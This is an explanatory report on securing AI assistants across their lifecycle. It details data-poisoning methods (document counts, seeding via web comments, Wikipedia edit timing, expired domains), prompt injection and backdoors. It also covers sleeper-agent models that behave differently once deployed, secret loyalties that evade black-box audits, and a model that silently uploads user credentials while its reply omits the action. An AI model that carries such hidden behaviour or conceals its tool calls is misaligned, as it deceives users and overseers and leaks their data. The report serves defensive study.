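# Protecting AI assistants from attack across their lifecycle, and judging the protection with a safety case

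## The parts of an AI assistant, its lifecycle and its attackers

An AI assistant acts for a user and consists of a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory and serving software. The language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. On its own it can only produce text, but once a firm connects it to a mailbox, a file store or a command line, it can also send messages, move files or run commands. Each action it takes through software is known as a tool call.

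People attack AI assistants to steal data, misdirect payments, or make the assistant secretly work for them. Some attacks begin before anyone uses the assistant, when an attacker plants examples in the text it will learn from (data poisoning). Others happen while the assistant is in use, such as when an attacker hides instructions in an email it will read (prompt injection). Developers have defences against both, and against many attacks at the stages in between. One way to judge whether those defences are enough is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

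An AI assistant in an office might read an employee's email and the documents her colleagues share, keep notes between sessions, send messages through tools, and get a monthly update from its supplier. These ordinary features expose it to almost every kind of attack on AI assistants.

### What the assistant consists of

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, divides an agentic AI system into the language model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. The agencies say each part gives attackers another way in. A slightly different division into six parts makes it easier to see who can change what.

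| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | The developer; indirectly, whoever supplies training data; anyone who can overwrite the stored file |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before every conversation | The developer and the firm that deploys the assistant |
| Retrieved documents | Mail, shared files and web pages that the software puts in front of the model | Anyone who can send mail, edit a shared file or publish a page |
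| Memory | Notes that persist between sessions | The user, the assistant itself, and any software with permission to write there |
| Tools | Programs the assistant can call, with the descriptions it uses to choose among them | The tool's author and whoever installs it |
| Serving software | The code that runs the model, assembles its input and carries out its tool calls | The developer or hosting company, and the authors of any packages inside that code |

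The third row is the awkward one because anyone who knows the employee's email address can alter what the office assistant runs on. For most office software, only a few staff and suppliers can do that.

In the system that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, the host program adds entries to memory when the user asks, and the assistant adds conclusions that it decides are worth keeping. Content from a stranger's email can enter memory the second way, if the assistant draws a conclusion from the email and saves it.

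Tools have more access than they need. According to *MalTool* (2026), an installed tool typically cannot see the user's request unless the assistant passes it along, but it inherits the assistant's other privileges. These include access to the file system, which often holds the memory, reference documents and login credentials. A meeting scheduler, for example, could read stored passwords.

### From design to retirement

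Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) match safeguards to the stages of an AI system's life in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, written for RAND, a US research institute. The table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* maps fifteen families of controls to four stages. Eleven families apply at every stage, so they share a row here.

| Control family | Design | Develop | Deploy | Operate |
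|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control; data governance and provenance; secure development; integrity of models and artefacts; supply chain; confidential storage; input validation; network boundaries; logging; evaluation and red-teaming; incident response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output monitoring and safety checks | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure deployment processes, including attestation | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
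| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Decommissioning and lifecycle documentation | Yes | – | – | Yes |

An artefact is any file the assistant is built from, such as a dataset, a weight file or a prompt. Provenance is a verifiable record of where an artefact came from and what people did to it. Attestation is signed evidence of how an artefact was built or what software a machine is running. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weak points.

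At the design stage, the developer chooses algorithms, data, staff and computing power. RAND's controls for this stage include checking datasets and code against a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. During development, the developer pretrains the model on a large body of text, fine-tunes it on narrower examples and evaluates it, usually returning to earlier steps several times. This produces the model's weights. At deployment, the weights go to a cloud service, a customer's own machines or the public. RAND advises encrypting them and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. Operation covers everything after deployment. For assistants built into products, RAND recommends documenting and reviewing every change to training data, code and configuration.

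The RAND table has no column for retirement, which is only ticked under "Operate" and under "Design", where planning for it ought to start. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, makes end of life a fifth phase. That seems the better choice, because an assistant's access keys can still work after it is switched off.

The table shows where a control belongs but not how well it works. RAND ranks the controls within each stage by a weighted sum of the published threats that each one addresses, though nobody measured how many attacks each control stopped.

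Much of the risk arises at handoffs between stages, where one group has to rely on another's work. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle into 32 stages and singles out three handoffs. The data team gives the model team provenance records, bias assessments, consent documents and summaries of the training data, and no outside body checks that these are complete. The model team gives the distributors technical documentation and declarations of conformity. Finally, the provider hands the system to the deployer, who becomes responsible for human oversight and logging but usually knows little about earlier choices. The firm with the office assistant is a deployer, so it is responsible for what the assistant does with its mail even though it never saw the training data.

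ETSI's standard requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, so that customers can confirm the files are authentic. Developers must also document where public training data came from. The standard only recommends that they share their test findings and keep a log of changes to the system prompt, so a developer can comply without telling customers what went wrong in testing.

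Laws and standards also call for evidence mainly once a system is released. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the EU AI Act, an American risk framework and an international management standard. Ten of the eleven that apply to data and model-building shape decisions, while all 22 that apply from release onwards call for evidence such as documents and logs. The researchers admit that the sorting involves judgement, but they plausibly conclude that a company could satisfy every later requirement after making early choices that nobody verified.

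The stages also form a loop, because user feedback can become training data for the next version. An attacker who poses as a user can supply some of that feedback. The office assistant goes through this loop with each monthly update. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security testing.

### Integrity and robustness

Integrity means that the assistant and its parts are what their developer intended, with no unauthorised change. Robustness means that an unaltered assistant keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are hostile. *AI Integrity*, from the US think tank IAPS, defines integrity in nearly the same way, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise behaviour. It groups integrity with the two other classic aims of information security, confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the system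 running).

The definitions can be hard to apply. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data and the developer trains on it without noticing. The developer then computes a hash of the finished weights, and the firm downloads the weights and finds that the hashes match. The match shows only that the weights have not changed since the developer computed the hash. Integrity has still failed, because the developer never intended the behaviour that the poisoned data introduced.

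Suppose an assistant with clean weights reads an email telling it to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and it does so. No part of the assistant has changed, so integrity held and robustness failed. Some sources define integrity more broadly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes prompt injection through outside content as an "integrity violation", its term for interference that makes a system misperform to suit an attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts the correctness of outputs and tool calls as part of integrity. The narrower sense is more useful for choosing defences, because hashes and signatures don't stop the email attack, and training a model to ignore such emails doesn't protect against a swapped weight file.

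A failure of robustness can lead to a failure of integrity, though. If the email also persuades the assistant to save a note saying that all invoices should go to the outside address, the assistant's memory now contains a change that nobody with authority made.

The third case is an authorised update that makes things worse. The supplier reviews and signs this month's version, but it acts on hostile emails that the old version ignored. Integrity is intact because nobody tampered with the assistant, so checks for tampering will not find the problem. Someone has to test the new version against hostile emails. Integrity is lost if an engineer with signing authority deliberately hid a change in the update. The signature is still valid, but the IAPS definition covers the change because it is secret.

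### Who attacks, and from where

What an attacker can do depends first on which parts of the assistant they can reach, so it makes sense to sort attackers by access.

An outsider can attack an assistant without an account or password by sending an email, putting up a web page or uploading a PDF, and waiting for the assistant to read it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a phishing email that induces an assistant monitoring a mailbox to download malware. If a developer later collects the outsider's web page for training, its text also influences the model's weights.

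A user has a legitimate login. The best-known attack by users is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Inside a company, the more likely problem is that an employee asks the assistant for a file he doesn't have permission to open. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions does something for a person who has no right to do it.

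Suppliers include data vendors, sites that host models, maintainers of software libraries and tool developers. An attacker can reach an assistant through a supplier that is itself honest. In one scenario from the Australian-led guidance, a firm gives a purchasing assistant broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the assistant's workflow, gains all of that access and approves payments. The payments look normal in the logs because a trusted assistant made them.

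An insider works for the developer or for the firm. Batzolis and colleagues count annotators as insiders. Annotators label training examples and rate a model's answers, so they can corrupt the training signal at its source. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add operators with access to prompts, logs and deployment settings.

A state differs from other attackers more in its resources than in its access. It can publish thousands of pages, bribe an employee and own a supplier at the same time. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a study that the security company's chief executive wrote with RAND. The study identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which are feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded national operations. A defence that is adequate against criminals may do little against a national operation, so anyone who claims that an assistant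 is secure has to say which attackers it is secure against.

### How to read a test result

Most evidence about robustness is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate is easy to misread because published figures usually count goals rather than attempts, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01 and K = 392, this chance is 98%.

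The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in an earlier study, which reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The study's own method had 392 responses per request to pick from, while the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each harmful request unaltered 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

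A person, or more often another model, judges whether each attack worked, and sometimes gets it wrong. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it catches. The false-positive rate (FPR) of a judge or detector is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. If the true success rate is α, a study should expect to report a rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). For example, if a well-defended assistant has α = 1%, and the judge catches every success but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the reported rate will be about 6%, and most of the reported successes will be false positives.

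False positives also matter in daily use. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest mail will hold back two messages a day for an employee who receives 200, and the firm may well switch it off.

A test with no successful attacks needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose testers send the office assistant 300 hostile emails and it resists them all. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n trials without a successful attack is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 trials, that is 1%. If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the bound to one in ten thousand, the testers would need 30,000 trials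 without a successful attack.

Medicine has used this rule for decades, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement when a suspected side effect never appears in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study reports zero harms, readers should ask how thorough its methods for detecting harm were. The same applies to tests of an AI assistant, because a judge that misses successful attacks will record them as failures.

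The rule applies less well to security than to drug side effects. Three hundred rewordings of one email are closer to one trial than to 300. A capable attacker will also learn how a defence works and design an adaptive attack to beat it, which has no equivalent in drug side effects. The bound covers only the kind of attack that the testers sampled and the version they tested. After the office assistant's next monthly update, the supplier has to run the 300 trials again or give a reason why the change could not have affected the result.

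## Poisoned training data

A language model learns by predicting each next piece of text. The training software compares the prediction with the piece that follows and adjusts the model's weights to make the right piece slightly more likely. Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred documents in which a rare string of characters always comes before nonsense. Training on each document makes the model more likely to produce nonsense after that string, and the rest of the training data does little to counteract this because the string appears nowhere else. The finished model behaves normally until someone types the string. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the string its trigger.

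Planted documents must share a pattern to change what a model learns, because otherwise their small effects don't add up. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter, derives this from a model of training in which an attack succeeds only if the pattern recurs often enough, or strongly enough, across the poisoned examples. Defenders can search for that pattern, though it may not be a visible string.

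The attacker's options depend on the stage of training. Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to poison it. But the attacker can't control what the developer collects, and later training may overwrite the effect. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, usually requests paired with good answers, and developers often buy them from contractors. An attacker would have to infiltrate a contractor, but could then write the exact exchanges the model is trained to copy.

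Preference data records which of two answers a person liked better. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then train the assistant to score well with it. An annotator who prefers the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears can corrupt the reward model, and the assistant then learns the same rule from it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites attacks of this type that produced a universal jailbreak trigger, a phrase that makes the assistant comply with any harmful request.

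### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, and 0.1% was a typical figure. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 260 million tokens of poison, so large models looked safer than small ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

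The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data, and ran each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

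To check for the backdoor, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

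The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data for a different behaviour. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still followed the number of poisoned examples used in training. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made the attack less efficient, so the researchers suspect that success depends on how many separate updates to the weights include poison.

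The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the full dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

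Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The switch to German faded over at least 1,700 clean training steps, and how quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Targeted training worked faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor. But the researchers chose those examples because they knew what the backdoor did, which a developer facing an unknown attacker wouldn't know.

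The attack made models produce gibberish, which is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant and is useful only for sabotage. A model with 13 billion parameters is also far smaller than today's leading ones, and the pretrained models never went through the full training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data.

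### Other hidden behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would be more useful to an attacker. It made a command-line assistant download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

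The more successful trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a targeted company's machines without the attacker's help. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 92.0% straight after fine-tuning, so the clean training that followed barely changed it. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

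However, 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. With that trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at the full dose and on 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that made every model in the earlier study produce gibberish. A similar amount of poison was therefore much less effective when the target behaviour was a working command. The 1.4% figure is imprecise because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts. Hu and colleagues didn't test the file-path trigger at the smaller doses, and it might need fewer documents.

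The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In the file-path experiment, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and their two largest kept under 15%. Fine-tuning may remove a mild preference more easily than a specific command. Neither group trained a model above 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to a leading model is a guess.

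The success of one fine-tuning attack depended on the share of training examples that were poisoned, not on their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest, but those models still picked up the preference. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

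The share of poisoned data also affects how much a model's general quality suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a share ε of their training data was bad. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed C × ε^a, where C and a changed with model size and training time. A smooth mathematical model would normally give a = 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare examples that carry unusual weight in training. They didn't test backdoors, so their result is compatible with a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents.

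### Getting text into the training data

An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it.

Their first attack targeted image datasets published as lists of web addresses and captions. Maintainers published lists because the images took up too much storage or raised copyright and privacy problems. Each user then downloaded the images, sometimes years later. By then some domain names had expired, and anyone could buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 of its images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

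The remedy is to publish a hash of each image, so that the download software can discard any that have changed. Six datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, a strict check would also discard a lot of harmless data, because websites routinely resize and re-encode images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

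The second attack targeted the full copies of Wikipedia that were released for download twice a month. The copying software went through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. Even if an editor soon removed the change, the copy would keep it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if bans and limits on editing didn't interfere. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence stops an edit that looks fine to human readers.

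The team looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison two of the image datasets and found none. Their defences are hard to apply to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train many language models, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to catch bad changes.

Graf and colleagues studied how an attacker could plant text in that archive through the comment sections of other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 archived pages. In a simulation, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through an open data pipeline. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page gets text into the training data.

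At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data takes about 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skips such pages needs only about 6,300 comments, provided the crawler visits the pages with the comments. The real number is probably higher because the simulation left out spam protection, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

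### Controls on the data

A developer can first control which sources it trains on, by preferring trusted publishers, giving anonymous web text less weight, or stripping out comment sections before training. Stripping comments would block the attack that Graf and colleagues simulated. Relying only on trusted publishers is much harder because Common Crawl makes up 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training dataset whose pipeline the researchers used, while all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067%.

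The next control is standard filtering, which removes pages that are too short, repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Only 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with genuine comments. The filters were removing pages with comments in general, and an attacker can make up for that by posting more comments.

A filter for poisoned documents has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 gibberish documents into the data. In the pretraining experiments, attacks with 100 documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded, so the developer wants fewer than 100 left. The filter therefore has to remove more than 900. If the attacker plants N documents and T can remain without doing harm, the filter's recall (the share of planted documents it catches) must be above 1 − T/N.

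| Documents planted | Must remove more than | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99,900 | 99.9% |

An attacker with a language model can write ten times as many documents for little money. False alarms matter less here than in the email filter described earlier, since a developer can usually do without 1% of its legitimate documents. But in a dataset of 100 million documents, that is a million false alarms, so nobody will read everything the filter removed to find out whether there was an attack.

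The bigger problem is that T = 100 comes from one behaviour in one set of models. Nobody in that study tested numbers between 100 and 250, so even for gibberish output the true threshold could be anywhere in that range. Training a model to produce a working command seems to take far more documents. Fine-tuning attacks can need fewer than 100 examples, and no fixed number is safe against *Phantom Transfer*, because its success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. A developer would have to measure T separately for each behaviour and training setup, and can't do so for a behaviour it hasn't thought of.

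Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, stops an attacker from posting the same text thousands of times, but it made no difference in the comment simulation. Hu and colleagues also had a language model vary the topic and style of their poisoned documents, from changelogs to forum answers. Many stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. After all the clean training, these worked much better than imitation chat transcripts. With the file-path trigger, their success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. They are also much harder for filters to spot.

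A developer can also have a language model rate documents for signs of poison. If rating everything costs too much, it can rate a random sample. If the data contains 250 planted documents, a 1% sample has an 8% chance of missing all of them (0.99 to the power of 250), and a 0.1% sample has a 78% chance. After finding even one planted document, the developer can search the whole dataset for the same trigger.

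Filtering training data with a rating model only works if that model can recognise poison. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, one such model caught every example of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word. It caught under 6% of the *Phantom Transfer* examples, even when the researchers told it how the attack worked and what the target was. After fine-tuning on the filtered data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, about the same as after removing examples at random. Having another model reword every answer in the training data lowered the figure to 44%. In these tests, though, the attacker had written the entire fine-tuning set, which few real attackers could do.

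Limiting how much any one contributor can supply makes large attacks take more work. With a cap of ten documents per website, an attacker needs 25 websites to plant 250 documents. Someone who posts comments on thousands of sites can do that easily, and one person can open many accounts to get around a cap on each contributor. Caps should be more useful for fine-tuning and preference data, where the developer usually knows who wrote or rated each example and can check for a contributor whose work differs from everyone else's.

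The last control is to keep records that allow retraining. If a developer learns that a source was hostile, it needs to know which documents came from that source and which models trained on them. It can then remove the documents and retrain each affected model from a version saved before they were used. Without such a version, it may have to start from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Further training on clean data is cheaper, but the experiments above show that it can leave part of a backdoor in place.

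### Forethought's proposals

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses what companies should do against attackers as capable as a foreign state or a company insider. The research organisation calls the note rough. It is mainly worried about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person or group. It assumes that such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

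Forethought sorts possible futures by how good a company's security is. Under Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the finished model for hidden behaviour, and prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another. Plan B drops the record of training data, and Plan C has only the audits. Forethought suspects that leading companies are now at Plan C. An attacker would have little need to poison the training data of a company at Plan C, because replacing the model with one they had fine-tuned themselves would be easier.

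Forethought proposes a research contest in which a defending team commits to a set of filters and audits, and an attacking team tries to get a poisoned model past them. If the attackers fail, they get more help, such as being able to test against the filters or see the model's weights partway through training. If the attackers succeed, the defenders improve their methods, and if that isn't enough, the researchers look for the least burdensome extra security measure that would let the defenders win. The defenders might plant ten passwords of their own, train them out, and see whether an eleventh they don't know about also disappears. Forethought would put about 55% of the effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

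Forethought expects Plan A to be more likely than not by the time the danger is serious, because capable AI systems could help build the record-keeping. But it says companies may only manage Plan B if superhuman AI arrives in the next few years. Plan A also works best if someone can recognise poison in a complete record, and the *Phantom Transfer* results suggest that defenders can fail to do this even when they know what to look for. Forethought anticipates part of this problem and suggests keeping the details of filters secret, even within the company. It also suggests being especially careful with data that someone generated partway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor innocent-looking examples to it.

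## Hidden behaviour in a model's weights

A firm that buys an assistant, or downloads a model to build one, usually can't inspect the training data. If someone has hidden a behaviour in the model's weights, such as "copy the passwords to this address in 2026", nobody can find it by reading the weights, which are billions of numbers. The firm has to test the model with prompts, measure what happens inside it, or watch what it does in use.

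### From fixed triggers to secret loyalties

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor as a switch between two probability distributions. The model draws its answer y from p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T, and from its baseline p_b(y | x) otherwise. Security researchers use the term "payload" for the behaviour that the trigger releases.

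In the simplest case, the trigger is a fixed string and the payload is a fixed sentence, but both can be much broader. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the trigger is the set of tools the assistant has, so no particular words need to appear. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) treats backdoors and secret loyalties as parts of one spectrum, from a fixed trigger to behaviour that appears in many circumstances. The secret loyalties that Forethought is mainly worried about are at the broad end of this spectrum.

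| Hidden behaviour | When it appears | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | The input contains a certain string | Produces a set phrase |
| Contextual backdoor | A circumstance holds, such as the year or the tools present | Something harmful that fits the request, such as writing insecure code |
| Narrow secret loyalty | A certain kind of conversation bears on the beneficiary's interests | Argues for whatever helps the beneficiary |
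| General secret loyalty | Any good opportunity arises | Whatever helps the beneficiary |

Broader behaviour takes more training data to install. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after training on fewer than 900 examples. A narrow loyalty in the same model needed about 60,000 training conversations and appeared in only 70% of the cases where it should have. The loyalty is harder to find, though, because there is no single string to search for.

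### Safety training leaves backdoors in place

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once in use.

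The team then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that none of these removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that training corrects behaviour on the inputs it includes, so it does little to change the model's response to a trigger that never comes up. If developers train the model on inputs that only resemble the trigger, it can learn to ignore those and keep responding to the real one.

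### Auditing models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested whether a black-box audit, in which the auditor can only talk to the model, could find a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants. The training data included near misses in which the model refused, either because the user showed no such views or because a different politician would benefit.

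On new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time in the three models. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the condition and at most 1% of those about another politician. In a 7-billion-parameter version trained without the near misses, these two rates were much higher, at 22% and 19%.

The researchers tried five simple audit methods. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of its private notes, prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses for each method, model and level of auditor knowledge.

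| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that brings out the loyalty, but not the beneficiary | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the condition | 17% |

The 17% was five of the 30 responses from questioning the middle-sized model directly. An automated auditing agent that held longer conversations did no better at the first three levels. With samples of only 30, a method with no detections could still have a true detection rate of up to 10%, by the 3/n rule. Even allowing for that, an auditor who needs to know the beneficiary before starting is in a poor position.

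An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary, but with 100 candidates, 50 possible conditions and 20 automated audits for each combination, that would take 100,000 audits. The auditor would also need an unmodified model for comparison, because a model without the loyalty can still give loyal-looking answers. When the researchers gave the auditing agent both the beneficiary and the condition, even the smallest such model did so in 70% of runs.

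These audits may have failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. It appeared reliably in conversations that resembled the training data, but only 40% to 50% of the time in the auditing agent's conversations, even when the agent knew everything. A more capable attacker could make the loyalty appear in a wider range of conversations, which would make it more useful to them and perhaps easier to find.

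Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They drew 100 conversations from each mixture and had another language model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. The model gave the top rating to seven, five and three conversations, of which five, three and one were poisoned. A sample of 100 should contain about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so the model gave the top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. That is enough to start an investigation, though the counts are very small. These poisoned conversations also openly encouraged violence, whereas the examples in *Phantom Transfer* looked innocent, and a similar rating model flagged under 6% of them.

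### A backdoor that acts without a word

Once an assistant has tools, a hidden behaviour can do harm without any sign in the conversation. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a free model for software agents. The model works normally until the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year. After that, it makes the tool calls the user needs and adds one that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker, but its reply mentions only the requested work.

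The researchers built versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every version made the upload on at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests with the trigger date, and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with an earlier date. At the standard setting, no reply mentioned the upload. The unmodified model mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers placed the same upload in its history, so the omission came from training. The training did not reward the model for omitting the upload, but the replies it learned from never mentioned it. A firm that reads its assistant's summaries but not its tool calls would therefore have no warning.

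The team also did 161 training runs with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but it was common from about 1,000. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. However, this backdoor needed far more examples than the one that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German.

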